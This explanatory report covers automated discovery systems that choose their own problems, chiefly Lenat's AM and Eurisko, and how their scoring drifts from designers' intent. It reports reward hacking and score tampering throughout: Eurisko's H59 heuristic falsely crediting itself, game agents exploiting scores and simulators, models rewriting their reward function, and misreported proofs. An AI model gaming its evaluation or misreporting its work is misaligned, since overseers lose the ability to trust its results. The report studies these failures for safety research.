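# How discovery systems that choose their own problems have drifted from their designers' intent

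## What does it mean for a discovery system to choose its own problems and to drift?

A discovery system is a computer program that generates concepts, conjectures, experiments or research projects and decides which to pursue. Researchers have built such programs since the 1970s. One of the first was AM, which Douglas Lenat wrote at Stanford to look for new mathematical concepts. Its successor, Eurisko, could also revise the rules that guided its search. Later examples include game-playing agents that earn points for novelty, language models that write their own training problems and, by 2026, research agents, which use a language model to carry out several stages of research with little human direction.

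Unlike most programs, these systems choose what to work on next, a step called problem selection. A chess program searches for good moves, but somebody else has already decided that it will play chess and what counts as winning. A discovery system has to choose between, say, another hour on prime numbers and an hour on something new, and no program can look up how important an idea will turn out to be. So its designers give it an interestingness measure, which is any score that ranks what is worth pursuing, whether a programmer wrote it, the system learned it or a language model supplies it. The score is a proxy for what the designers wanted, and in several documented cases the system ended up optimizing the score instead.

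### The loop these systems share

The systems have quite different parts but run the same cycle. They generate candidates, score them, work on the best, and store the results, which they use to build the next candidates.

In *EURISKO*, Lenat (1983) described a program that chose its work at three levels. It picked a topic such as number theory, then a task within it, such as finding examples of prime palindromes, and then a heuristic for the task, which is a rule of thumb that usually helps but sometimes misleads. One heuristic was, roughly, to find an extreme example of a concept by taking the base step of its recursive definition. Each concept had a number for its worth (650 for the union of two sets), and each task had a rating based on the reasons for doing it. The program stayed on one topic for minutes or, rarely, days of computing time. Lenat justified this by arguing that a researcher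 who drops a subject as soon as it slows down will make only superficial discoveries in many fields. Programs of this type produce new concepts and also conjectures, which are statements that fit the examples tried so far but lack a proof.

Reinforcement learning implements the loop differently. An agent acts, receives a number called a reward, and learns by trial and error to favour actions that bring more reward. Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, give the example of a home robot that gains reward for putting a mug in the sink and loses it for breaking the mug. An outside task defines that reward, whereas an agent computes an intrinsic reward from its own experience, for instance from how badly it predicted what it just saw. An agent with an intrinsic reward is a simple discovery system, because nobody has told it which places or skills to spend time on. It can also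 fail in odd ways. For example, it may stop in front of a television showing static because it can't predict the next image.

Many recent systems use a language model for scoring, which can compare two research proposals and pick one. The model can respond to qualities that nobody has managed to put into a formula, but its errors are harder to foresee than a formula's because its criteria are not written down.

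### Four forms of drift, and exhaustion

Drift is a lasting shift of a system's effort towards things that satisfy its score but not its designers' intent, meaning what they said they wanted the system to find or learn. It takes four forms, which one imaginary program can illustrate. Suppose a team builds a program to search for conjectures about whole numbers. The team wants conjectures that a number theorist would care to prove, but the program scores each one by how many numerical tests it passes and how many of the program's stored concepts it connects.

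After a month the store is full of sentences that join two known facts with the word "and". They pass every test and connect plenty of concepts, but no number theorist would find them interesting. This is an example of score mismatch, in which the highest-scoring problems are not the valuable ones even though nothing has interfered with the score.

Score tampering means that the system changes its own scoring or takes credit it has not earned. Suppose a program stores its scores with its conjectures, and its rewriting rules can change both. One rule happens to multiply the score of every statement it rewrites by ten. Those statements then rank highest, so the program applies the rule more often.

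Loophole finding depends on a flaw in the simulator, the rules or the checker. For example, if the test routine stores numbers in 32 bits, a large enough power of two wraps around to zero, and the program can collect statements about large powers that are false but pass every test.

Problem substitution is more a fault in what a program reports than in how it is scored. For example, a program tries to prove that every odd number has a certain property, proves it only for odd multiples of fifteen, and reports that it has proved the original claim.

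Exhaustion is a failure too, but it is not drift. The program has combined its thirty starting concepts in every way its rules allow, and what remains is dull. Its scores fall, accurately reflecting the drop in value. Lenat diagnosed AM this way, attributing its eventual failure to its inability to discover powerful new heuristics for the fields it had opened up. A drifting system needs a better score or a better-protected one, but an exhausted system needs new ways of generating candidates, because a better score would only confirm that the remaining ones are dull.

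Writers on AI safety usually use the term reward hacking for getting a high reward in a way the designers did not want. The term covers score mismatch, score tampering and loophole finding. Dharna and colleagues divide it by whether the flaw lies in the reward or in the environment, though they concede that the boundary is fuzzy. One of their cases involves both kinds of flaw. Agents in the strategy game StarCraft II earned reward for damaging enemy units, so they let the enemy's shields grow back so they could damage them again. After the researchers prevented this, the agents found a way to break the simulator.

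Tampering has a sharper definition. In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2019) reserve the term for improper influence on the function that computes the reward or on the information that reaches it, and exclude merely gaming a reward function. Some cases are still hard to classify. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched a robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object, which looks like tampering with the judge's information, although the hand altered no code and no score. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) uses a finer scheme of six categories, with separate ones for interfering with the reward mechanism and for an agent modifying its own reward processing. None of the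 six is specific to problem substitution, which matters a great deal when the system's product is a written report.

### What selection does to an imperfect score

The general principle behind score mismatch is Goodhart's law. Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy in 1975, observed that a statistical regularity tends to break down once someone uses it for control. The popular wording comes from the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four mechanisms. In the regressional case, selecting for a score also selects for its errors. In the extremal case, the old link between score and value may no longer hold at extreme scores. In the causal case, acting on the score can break the causal link that made it informative, as when a teacher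 changes the grades. In the adversarial case, other agents with their own goals may exploit the measure.

The regressional effect is the mildest of these, and it affects every inexact score. Suppose, for example, that each candidate has a true value and an error, both independent normal variables with mean 0 and variance 1, and that the score is their sum. The score then has variance 2 and a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function* (Balakrishnan, Rychtář and colleagues, 2024) gives a formula for the expected maximum of n standard normal draws, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, which is about 3.24 for n = 1,000. The best of 1,000 candidates therefore has an average score of 3.24 × 1.41, or about 4.6.

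How much of that 4.6 is real? *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of learned reward scores, contains the general answer for normal variables. With both means at zero it reduces to:

expected true value = score × Var(value) / (Var(value) + Var(error))

With equal variances the fraction is one half, so the winner's true value is only about 2.3. The same two formulas give other cases:

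| Candidates | Variance of error | Winner's score | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 | 6.9 | 3.4 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 4 | 7.2 | 1.4 | 3.2 |

Here, a search over a million candidates still yields a better winner than a search over a thousand, though the gap between the winner's score and its true value is also larger. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) calls this pattern benign, meaning that the score gives almost no information about which of the very top candidates is better, but true value keeps rising as selection gets stricter.

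That comfort depends on the errors having light tails, meaning that very large errors are extremely rare. Suppose that ten of the thousand candidates also trigger a bug worth ten extra points. The winner will almost certainly come from those ten. It will score about 12.2, but its true value will be only about 1.1, because the search has in effect chosen the best of ten instead of the best of a thousand. This bug adds a fixed ten points, whereas a properly heavy-tailed error has no maximum size. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if error and value are independent and the error's tail is sufficiently heavier, the expected true value of the candidates that pass a cut-off score falls back to the average of the whole pool as the cut-off rises. It also proves that if the error is suitably light-tailed and value has no ceiling, expected true value grows without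 limit.

In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) calculate how closely a score must correlate with true value when its errors are heavy-tailed. If the errors follow a power law, a correlation of 0.9 does not justify selecting more narrowly than the top 49 percent of candidates. Selecting the top 1 percent safely requires a correlation of about 0.99995. The outcome is worse if the least valuable candidates have the largest errors. In an example by Majka and El-Mhamdi, true value then falls to its minimum as the score rises. This condition is plausible for a discovery system, where a statement can pass every test precisely because it is empty.

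The evidence is mixed on which regime real scores fall into. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, programs that learn to predict human preferences, and found their scores broadly consistent with light tails. However, *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* reports experiments in which true reward, approximated by a stronger model, rose and then fell as optimisation continued, which the simple normal model rules out. The paper attributes this mainly to the extremal mechanism. For instance, a score learned from examples in which longer answers did better may keep rewarding length well past the point where it helps.

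A score may also be wrong in a way that isn't random, because it omits something. In *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, Wang and Huang (2026) model an agent with limited effort whose work has more qualities than its evaluator measures, and show that in this model the agent shifts effort away from the unmeasured ones. The size of the shift depends on how far the agent's behaviour is driven by the score rather than by a goal it has already taken on. They also conjecture, without a full proof, that a sufficiently capable agent moves from gaming an evaluation to degrading it, or in this report's terms, from score mismatch to score tampering.

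Discovery systems build new candidates from old winners, whereas the calculations above treat candidates as fresh draws. Suppose each winner becomes the parent of the next thousand candidates, and each child's true value differs from its parent's by a new normal step. If the error also passes from parent to child, with a new step added each time, then after ten rounds the score is about 46 and the true value about 23. This is the case of a score with a persistent blind spot. If each round instead had a new judge with independent errors, the true value would still reach about 23, but the last winner would score only about 25. In this model, inherited errors make the store look twice as good as it is without making the finds worse.

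The steps in true value will probably shrink, though. As the good finds run out, candidates differ less in true value but may still differ just as much in error. Once the variance of true value has fallen to 0.1, only an eleventh of a winner's lead is real. Running out of good finds can therefore cause drift even if the score doesn't change.

A feedback loop can also change the errors. El-Mhamdi and Hoang simulated a recommendation algorithm that alters its user's tastes, scored by a measure that underestimates the change. Across 100,000 candidate algorithms, the measure had a correlation of 0.8 with the true goal, but the algorithm that scored highest on the measure reached only 986 on the goal, compared with 56,539 for the best candidate. They present this toy simulation as only suggestive, but a system whose store consists of its own past output has the same kind of feedback.

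### What counts as evidence of drift

Showing that a system drifted requires a record of what someone wanted and a record of what the system did. The statement of intent should ideally date from before the run, since people easily revise their hopes once they have seen the output. The record of what the system pursued should show how it spread its effort over time, because one silly conjecture among a thousand is not a lasting shift. Someone also has to judge the results by a standard other than the system's score, because a drifting system still scores very well.

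An agent trained to play the boat-racing game CoastRunners clearly departed from its designers' intent. Dharna and colleagues quote the researchers' own account, which says they had assumed that the game's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle indefinitely and knock over three targets as they reappeared, and it outscored human players by 20 percent on average. Anyone watching could tell without the score that the boat had not finished. This agent did not choose its own problem. Systems that do are much harder to judge independently, because there is no similarly clear test of whether a problem is "interesting".

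Even with good evidence that a system's effort shifted, researchers may not know how the shift happened. PAIRED is a training method in which one program designs levels for two learners and earns reward when the second outperforms the first. Dharna and colleagues report that in a robotics trial, the level-designing program appeared to apply stronger forces to the first learner and make the task easier for the second. The researchers never fully established how it distinguished the two learners.

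Most known cases came to light by accident, a problem *Specification Gaming and a Constrained Reinforcement Learning Mitigation in a Cleaning Gridworld* (2026) points out in the literature. It instead builds the gap between score and goal into a small test world, where the gap can be measured exactly, though the setting is artificial. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026), a review that grades studies on their validity, finds only a weak positive signal in two studies of reward hacking by language models. One of the two trained models on a series of increasingly gameable tasks, and the models then rewrote their own reward function in under 1 percent of held-out trials. The reviewers note that such training may not arise naturally and that the two studies measured related but distinct things.

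Collections of anecdotes have the opposite strengths. Dharna and colleagues gathered 26 cases, 16 of them new first-hand accounts. They list the source of each case and leave out most demonstrations staged to provoke bad behaviour. An earlier collection, *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), urged practitioners to doubt their ability to specify a robust fitness function, the score that an evolutionary search optimizes. Such cases show that a behaviour occurs but not how often, because nobody collects the runs in which nothing odd happened.

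The difficulty is more basic for the early programs, because often only the author reported what they did. Lenat built AM, ran it, chose which results to describe and explained why it stopped. Ritchie and Hanna (1984), in *AM*, used the program as their example of a wider fault in AI research, and found its techniques "somewhat obscure" despite its impressive performance. Outsiders can now check part of Lenat's account against his source code. White_Flame, in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, describes finding the files in a public archive after a chance conversation in November 2023. The code can show how the programs computed their scores, but it is less useful for learning which runs Lenat left out of his papers.

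## How did AM decide what to study, and why did its discoveries run out?

Lenat built AM for his doctorate, and his thesis, *AM* (1976), is the main account of how it worked. The program began with 115 concepts from elementary set theory, such as union, deletion and equality, but no concept of number or proof. Within a couple of hours of computing time it had about 300 concepts, including multiplication, square roots and prime numbers, and had conjectured two well-known statements about primes. After that it produced less and less of value. Lenat reported that its performance got worse the further it moved from its starting concepts, and researchers disagreed for the next decade about why.

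### How the program ranked its tasks

Lenat stored each concept as a frame, a record with labelled slots. He used about 25 kinds of slot, including ones for definitions, examples, generalizations, conjectures and the concept's worth. Most slots were blank at the start, and all of AM's work was filling or checking them. A couple of hundred concepts with ten or twenty blank slots each gave AM up to 4,000 possible tasks. Each task took ten or twenty seconds, so AM could carry out only a small share of them.

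AM kept an agenda of tasks in order of priority. It took the top task, ran the relevant heuristics, and then took whichever task was now on top. Heuristics proposed the tasks and carried them out. Lenat counted 250 heuristics in his summary and 242 in his appendix. Each had a condition and a list of actions, and an action could fill a slot, create a concept or add a task to the agenda. For example, one heuristic fired when random trials almost never satisfied some test, and proposed looking for a looser version of the test.

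Every task came with reasons. A reason was an English sentence with a rating from 0 to 1,000, which a small formula inside the proposing heuristic worked out. AM couldn't interpret the sentences. It could only check whether two of them were identical, so that the same reason did not count twice. Tasks that resembled the previous one got an extra reason, "focus of attention", which kept the program on a subject for a while. One global formula then combined the ratings:

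priority = R × (0.2 × worth of action + 0.3 × worth of slot + 0.5 × worth of concept)

R is the square root of the sum of the squared ratings, divided by 1,000 and capped at 1. In Lenat's example, the task is to check the examples of prime numbers. Checking had a worth of 100, the examples slot 700 and the concept of primes 800, so the sum in brackets is 20 + 210 + 400 = 630. The four reasons for the task were rated 200, 300, 200 and 500, which gives R = 0.648 and a priority of 408. AM also divided the priority by ten to set how many seconds of computing time it would spend on the task, in this case about 41.

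Lenat called the formula an ad hoc guess that he had expected to revise but never did, because it worked. He thought its exact form unimportant as long as good new reasons raised a task's priority and better concepts ranked higher. He also listed some faults. For instance, AM counted two reasons in full even if they were the same reason in different words. The fixed worths of the slots also had to be in the right order. If "specializations" outranked "examples", AM could keep making narrower versions of a concept "long after the concept has been constrained into vacuousness". That would have been score mismatch, and two constants that Lenat set by hand prevented it.

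### From equal lists to prime numbers

AM's route to numbers began with a test of whether two lists are equal. In Lenat's illustration, AM tries the test on 244 random pairs of lists and only two pass. The heuristic for rarely satisfied tests then proposes loosening the test, and rates the reason for doing so at three times the ratio of failures to successes, 3 × 242/2 = 363. AM arrived at the looser test "has the same length as".

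A heuristic called CANONIZE performed the next step. Kenneth Haase, who rebuilt Lenat's later program Eurisko at MIT under the name Cyrano, describes in *Discovery Systems* (1986) how CANONIZE took a strict relation and a looser one and looked for a standard form that would make loosely matching objects strictly equal. In this case, it replaced every element of a list with the symbol T, so (A B C) and (X Y Z) both became (T T T), which is a way of writing the number three. AM reached this concept at its 44th task, and Lenat named it "Numbers".

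At Task 57, AM then defined multiplication as an operation that takes two collections, replaces each element of one with a copy of the other, and pools the results. Collections of three and four elements, for example, produce one of twelve. AM later reached the same operation by three other routes, including repeated addition, and these agreements raised its worth. When AM defined squaring, the new concept inherited multiplication's current worth of 600.

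By Task 65, AM had defined the divisors of a number and was collecting examples. A heuristic that favoured extreme cases then led it to look for numbers with very few divisors in Task 66. It found no numbers with zero divisors, only the number 1 with one, 24 numbers with exactly two, and 11 with exactly three. All 11 were perfect squares. In Task 67, AM took their square roots and found that each root had exactly two divisors. It also found that squaring a number with two divisors gave a number with three. AM estimated the probability of a coincidence at less than one in a thousand and raised the worth of all three concepts. The user then named the numbers with two divisors "Primes".

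The table gives the worths Lenat printed. The priorities come from putting those worths into his formula for the task of checking a concept's examples, with the same four reasons as the example above.

| Concept | Worth before | Worth after | Priority before | Priority after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Divisors of a number | 300 | 400 | 246 | 279 |
| Numbers with two divisors (primes) | 100 | 600 | 181 | 343 |
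| Numbers with three divisors (squares of primes) | 200 | 700 | 214 | 376 |

One surprising regularity nearly doubled the priority of work on primes. It also left the squares of primes with a higher worth than the primes themselves, because AM gave both concepts the same bonus of 500 and the squares had started 100 points ahead. No number theorist would agree with that ranking, but the error probably did little harm, since Lenat's sample record for primes elsewhere in the thesis lists their worth as 800.

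AM next looked at all the ways of writing a number as a product. For 12 these are 12, 2 × 6, 2 × 2 × 3 and 3 × 4. From this one case it generated 13 conjectures, two of which survived a check against 26 examples. One was that every number has a factorization into primes. At Task 80 AM found that there was never more than one such factorization. After excluding 0 and 1, it had the unique factorization theorem, also called the fundamental theorem of arithmetic, though it had no means of proving it.

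The same procedure applied to sums led, at Task 106, to Goldbach's conjecture that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. AM printed a prediction that the conjecture would be "cute but useless". This prediction came from an earlier note, not from any study of the conjecture. When a heuristic created the concept of primes as an extreme case of divisors, it attached a note that conjectures linking primes to multiplication or division would be valuable. Goldbach's conjecture links primes to addition, so it didn't qualify. Lenat thought the prediction was correct, although mathematicians have worked on the problem since 1742.

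### What AM did with the rest of its time

Much of AM's output was ordinary school arithmetic, such as odd and even numbers, doubling and halving, and perfect squares. It also isolated fourth powers and fourth roots. It defined pairs of primes that differ by two in an unusual way, through cases where two primes add up to a third (one of the two being added has to be 2). Lenat most valued its discovery of numbers with unusually many divisors, the opposite extreme from primes. He wrote an appendix on them, and Ramanujan had studied them decades earlier. Lenat didn't credit AM with any new mathematics made entirely on its own, and he said that several of its previously unknown concepts "should have stayed that way". When he added concepts from plane geometry, AM rediscovered similar and congruent triangles and a geometric version of Goldbach's conjecture, about approximating any angle up to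 180 degrees as the sum of two angles that each measure a prime number of degrees.

Task 107 is typical of AM's weaker work. A warning had just appeared that no task on AM's agenda was worth more than 200. AM then defined the numbers that are the sum of two primes in exactly one way, spent up to ten seconds looking for examples and found 11, but no pattern. Lenat thought the investigation was probably fruitless, and AM marked the concept for deletion if nothing came of it. When Lenat repeated the session with a user who told AM to keep going, it separated out the odd numbers of this kind and found that each is a prime plus two. This is trivially true, because two primes can only have an odd sum if one of them is 2.

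A user could steer AM in other ways. The program printed its top few tasks, and the user could interrupt and choose a different one. Lenat noted that the user in his printed example never did this and only asked for explanations and renamed things. However, one of AM's rules raised the priority of any task involving a concept the user had recently referred to, so typing "Primes" probably steered the program in a direction that someone who knew some number theory would have liked.

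The printed example is also a selection, showing nine of the 43 tasks from Task 65 to Task 107. Lenat wrote that about half of the tasks he cut were interesting in themselves, but that all of them were tangential to the story he was telling. He included longer traces in an appendix, one of them unedited, but a reader who knows AM only from the example will think it stuck to one line of research far more than it did.

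### Rival explanations of the decline

Lenat's original explanation was that AM could not discover new heuristics. He saw heuristics as "compiled hindsight", rules that people condense from their experience of what tends to work in a field, and AM had no such experience of the fields it opened up. When it reached primes, its only new guidance was the note about multiplication and division, which came from a template. Everything else it applied to primes was a general rule about sets, operations or concepts of any sort. Lenat had also written every formula for rating a reason, and AM could not write more.

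Lenat later came to think that this explained why AM's discoveries ran out better than it explained why they had come at first. In *Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (1984), he and Brown ask why the program had succeeded at all. Lenat's answer, in his paper on Eurisko, was that AM was really an automatic programming system. Its concepts were short pieces of code in the programming language Lisp, and its basic operations changed that code, for example by removing a recursive step, dropping an argument or feeding one function into another. Lisp draws heavily on mathematics, so small changes to a useful mathematical function often produce another one.

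List equality shows how a small change to a short Lisp definition can produce a new concept. A recursive definition of equality compares the first elements of two lists and then applies itself to the rest. If we delete the comparison, the remaining code only checks that both lists end at the same time, which defines equal length, a first step toward the concept of number. Lenat conceded that any program that generated enough short Lisp functions would produce some that an observer could interpret as equally sophisticated concepts. On this view, AM's discoveries declined because it built new definitions on earlier ones and so moved away from short code, where a random change is likely to produce something meaningful. Lenat found that the same kind of change, applied to heuristics instead of mathematical functions, almost always produced useless rules.

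Ritchie and Hanna's more basic complaint was that nobody could tell from the published account what AM's success depended on. Lenat had described the control structure as nothing more than picking the top task and doing it. But Ritchie and Hanna pointed out that the conditions of some rules depended on what the program had already tried, and that other rules seemed to be mixed in with the control code. Some printed rules also relied on phrases, such as "structurally similar", that Lenat never defined. Much of the discovery might therefore have happened in procedures that the thesis did not explain.

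Small signs of the same trouble appear elsewhere. One sample task in the thesis has reasons rated 100, 100 and 200 and a priority of 300, but the priority formula would give those ratings at most 245, even if every worth were 1,000. The example is probably an illustration with round numbers, but a footnote applies the formula to it. Accounts of the discovery of primes also differ. Lenat attributed it to the heuristic for extreme cases, whereas Haase's *Discovery Systems* (1987), a later paper with the same main title, credits a rule that forms the overlap of two concepts.

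In his reply, Lenat agreed with the critics' general point about how researchers in the field reported their work, though he wished they had used somebody else's program to make it. He admitted he had been sloppy in places and said they had guessed correctly how the rules were stored. AM had about 150 separate chunks of rule code, some of them very large, because he had often coded several rules together. But he insisted that the control structure was as simple as he had described and that the complexity was in the rules. He said the obscure passages were about writing and testing tiny Lisp programs, which was a fundamental source of AM's power.

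This answers any suggestion that AM was a fake, but not the main complaint, which it partly confirms. A reader of the thesis would think that a few hundred rules of mathematical good sense had produced AM's discoveries, but Lenat was now saying that knowledge of how to write Lisp mattered just as much. Haase, who thought the criticism careful, suggested it may have been a case of theorists criticizing experimentalists.

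Haase thought the Lisp explanation was correct but incomplete. He calculated that the first definition of multiplication was one syntactic step from AM's starting point and that divisors were five steps away. An exhaustive search would have found both. He considered it a more important achievement that AM formed new classes of object, such as numbers and primes, and then used them to form further concepts. A discovery program can keep going only if its methods work on what they produce. AM's rule for forming the overlap of two concepts meets this condition, because the overlap is itself a concept and can overlap with others.

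CANONIZE fails the test because it recognized only a handful of ways in which lists can vary, such as the order or identity of their elements. Once it had turned lists into rows of identical Ts, it had no variation left to work on. Haase reports that AM used it only once. AM therefore could not repeat the step that opened up number theory, whereas a more general version of CANONIZE might have led it to fractions or to arithmetic with remainders. This explanation is the most specific because it identifies which part of AM failed. It also agrees with Lenat's first diagnosis that AM's concepts had outgrown its heuristics. But Haase had no working demonstration. In 1987 Cyrano had not yet made these further discoveries, though he expected it to, and he had barely begun to work out which new concepts it should discard.

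Thomas Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, complained that nobody had properly tested any of this. In *Lenat's AM program*, Dietterich (1987) counted three explanations from Lenat and his co-authors alone, most recently that such programs need a vast store of common knowledge about the world. He added a fourth, that AM's operations might have generated a space so dense in interesting concepts that neither the heuristics nor the use of Lisp made much difference. He cited as support the work of Weimin Shen, a student at Carnegie Mellon, whose operators rediscovered addition, multiplication, square roots, logarithms and more by brute force, without touching the internal code of the starting concepts.

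Shen's results count against the view that AM needed to alter Lisp code to find arithmetic. They are less of a problem for Haase, because the list Dietterich gives contains only operations, and not primes or the concept of number. Dietterich also said that AM very rarely used mutation, which contradicts Lenat. Two specialists still disagreed about something so basic eleven years after the thesis, which is good evidence for Ritchie and Hanna's criticism. Ritchie later observed in *Learning from AM* (1991) that very little work had built on the apparent breakthrough.

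### Drift or exhaustion?

Lenat's stated intent makes it hard to say whether AM drifted. He wrote that the program's "sole aim" was to maximize the priority of the tasks at the top of its agenda, and that it would have been acceptable for AM to stay in set theory and never find numbers. If maximizing priority was the goal, AM could not drift from it. But he also compared known mathematics to narrow ridges above a plain of trivia, and he designed the priority scores to keep AM on the ridges. By that standard AM could have drifted, but its trouble was almost entirely that it ran out of discoveries.

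The warning at Task 106 is the best evidence that AM's scores fell along with the quality of its ideas. AM carried on because it had no rule for stopping. Lenat explained in his reply that when the highest task priority dropped below a threshold, AM ran a special set of rules to suggest more tasks. So AM seems to have investigated odd sums of primes late in its run more because they were the best tasks on a poor list than because it was pursuing a bad score.

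The record includes some score mismatch, in the high worth AM gave squares of primes and in the cycles of specialization that Lenat prevented. Neither seems to have dominated a run. Score tampering was hardly possible, because AM could raise a concept's worth but could not rewrite the rules for raising it.

The score may still have hastened the exhaustion by undervaluing some concepts. AM defined exponentiation as repeated multiplication but dropped it because it found no obvious properties. It also passed over the ways of splitting a number into a sum, which Lenat called a "crime of omission". He blamed the end of AM's progress in number theory on its failure to master exponentiation, remainders, greatest common divisors and the relation "greater than". A low score late in a run could therefore mean that the good ideas had run out or that AM could no longer recognize one. Lenat's remedy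 was new heuristics, which could both propose better concepts and judge them, and he built Eurisko to look for such heuristics.

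## What did Eurisko do once it could change its own heuristics?

Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976, the year he finished his thesis on AM. He planned to let the program explore heuristics as well as subjects like sets and numbers. In Eurisko every heuristic was also a concept, with slots and a score like any other, so one heuristic could examine, copy, edit or delete another. This offered a way to keep making discoveries after the point where AM had run out, but it also meant that heuristics could change the scores used to rank them.

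### How Eurisko edited a heuristic

Lenat called the early results "terrible". He had stored each heuristic as two blocks of Lisp code, one for its conditions and one for its actions, and many of the blocks were over a page long. A random change to a page of code nearly always breaks it. He fixed this by dividing the blocks among dozens of specialized slots. One slot held a quick test of whether the heuristic might apply, and another held the conjectures it would make. The average piece of code shrank from 60 lines to three, and edits began to produce heuristics worth keeping. Eurisko could also define new kinds of slot, and did so about once for every seven heuristics it found.

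In one of Lenat's examples, a heuristic called H12 had a good record, so another heuristic proposed generalizing it, and Eurisko replaced an AND in H12's quick test with an OR. The new version passed the quick test much more often but was actually relevant no more often than before. Eurisko deleted it and wrote several new heuristics, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One prohibited replacing AND with OR in a heuristic's conditions, and another prohibited changing the main connective in any slot. Most of these were too sweeping, so Eurisko gave each only some chance of being followed and recorded how it performed. Two became permanent, one in modified form.

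### What the Worth numbers controlled

Every concept in Eurisko had a Worth between 0 and 1,000. Concepts that stood for things outside the program also had a MyWorth, which measured how useful the program's own record of the thing had been. The energy gun, a weapon in a war game, started at 500 on both. Its Worth fell to 100 because ships that carried it kept losing. Its MyWorth fell to 400 because Eurisko spent time comparing it with other weapons and learned little. Other things being equal, Eurisko ran heuristics with a higher Worth sooner.

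Logs of three runs from March 1981 show how the numerical Worth of heuristics affected Eurisko's choice of work. In Lenat's (1981) log of 20 March, tasks are tagged with the heuristics that should get credit for them. The log also includes part of a heuristic called H1, which set the priority of each task it proposed to the average of its own Worth and the Worth of the concept the task would study. A heuristic with a high Worth could therefore raise the priority of its own proposals.

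The run that Lenat (1981) logged on 29 March fits the same rule. Whenever Eurisko made a new concept, it added a task to look for examples or applications of it. The priorities of these tasks match the average of the new concept's Worth and 702, which was apparently the Worth of the heuristic that proposed them:

| New concept | What Eurisko changed | Worth of new concept | Average with 702 | Priority in the log |
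|---|---|---|---|---|
| H19-1 | A print setting, from 14 to 1 | 150 | 426 | 426 |
| H19-4 | Its Worth, from 150 to 814 | 814 | 758 | 758 |
| H5-4 | Its Worth, from 151 to 291 | 291 | 496.5 | 496 |
| Worth-1 | Its Worth, from 305 to 71 | 71 | 386.5 | 386 |

H19-4 was a copy of the heuristic H19 that differed only in its Worth, the score that affected its priority. Eurisko had picked a slot of H19 at random to generalize, and it happened to pick the Worth slot. In this run, the score rose both times Eurisko generalized a Worth and fell both times it specialized one. A heuristic could therefore gain priority from a random edit that left its behaviour unchanged.

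The damage in this case was small. H19's job was to delete new concepts that duplicated old ones, and Eurisko marked H19-4 for destruction as a duplicate because the comparison ignored Worth. But the task of studying H19-4 stayed on the agenda with a priority of 758, compared with 426 for its siblings, and Eurisko turned to it next. Five days earlier, in a run logged on 24 March (Lenat, 1981), Eurisko had not flagged a copy of H1 that differed only in its Worth. Lenat had probably added the check between the two runs.

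The 24 March log contains a different fault. Eurisko printed the same conjecture about a heuristic called H5 six times, under six different numbers. It then gave the task of specializing H5 a priority of 1,000, the top of the scale, with the explanation "Conjec-2 and 15 other reasons". A similar task for H1, backed by one conjecture, got 709. AM did not count an identical reason twice, but Eurisko probably treated the copies as different reasons because they had different numbers.

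Eurisko then tried to specialize seven slots of H5. Three attempts failed and four produced variants. One variant had a different print setting, one had lost some words from its description, and one had a changed list of its own variants. Only the fourth changed when the heuristic would run, from at most seven tasks to exactly seven. This is a small case of score mismatch, because repetition raised a priority that should have reflected promise, but a few wasted tasks don't amount to a lasting shift.

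### The heuristic that took credit for other heuristics' work

The best-known case of score tampering in an early discovery system is H59, which Lenat described as one of the first heuristics Eurisko synthesized. Its Worth quickly rose to 999. Lenat was excited but could not see why it was so good until he monitored it closely. He found that whenever another part of the program made a conjecture with a high worth, H59 added its own name to the list of discoverers.

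This behavior did not require H59 to plan. Eurisko produced many variants of its heuristics and raised the Worth of those credited with valuable discoveries. A heuristic can gain Worth by finding good conjectures, but it gains more by adding its name to other heuristics' conjectures, because it then shares the credit for every success without having to find anything itself. H59 falsified the information that went into the credit formula without changing the formula itself, which meets Everitt and colleagues' definition of tampering.

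After interviewing Lenat, the science writer George Johnson gave a slightly different account in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984). In his version, the heuristic searched the pool of new concepts for those with the highest Worth and put its name in the slot that recorded their creator. In Lenat's, it added its name to conjectures as they appeared, not to existing concepts. The mechanism is essentially the same. Johnson presumably heard the story from Lenat, so his account is not independent evidence.

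Neither account records how long H59 lasted or how much of Eurisko's time it affected. So H59 is good evidence that a self-modifying program can start tampering with its score, but weaker evidence of drift. H59 probably wasn't an isolated case, because Lenat wrote that "this generic type of finessing" proved particularly hard to prevent.

### Why Lenat had to protect some of the code

Eurisko's heuristics had full access to the system's code, so they could have changed even the obvious fix, a rule against false credit. A later edit could have weakened the rule, deleted it or given it so low a Worth that it seldom ran. A second rule to protect the first would have been just as exposed.

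Lenat eventually set aside a small "meta-level" of code that the rest of the system could not modify. He did not list its contents, but to stop H59 it must have included at least the code that recorded credit or a check on that recording. This protection prevents a heuristic from falsifying its record, but it can't correct a bad scoring formula. The six copies of the conjecture about H5, for example, raised a priority without anything tampering with the scoring code. The difference between tampering with a score and exploiting a bad formula still matters for modern research agents that exploit their evaluators.

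Lenat reported a second, stranger failure during what he called a "daring but ill-advised experiment". Eurisko produced a heuristic to the effect that all machine-made heuristics were terrible and that the program should eliminate them. This heuristic was itself machine-made, and Eurisko happened to eliminate it early. Lenat regarded this as luck. If it had been eliminated last, Eurisko could have lost everything it had learned about how to search.

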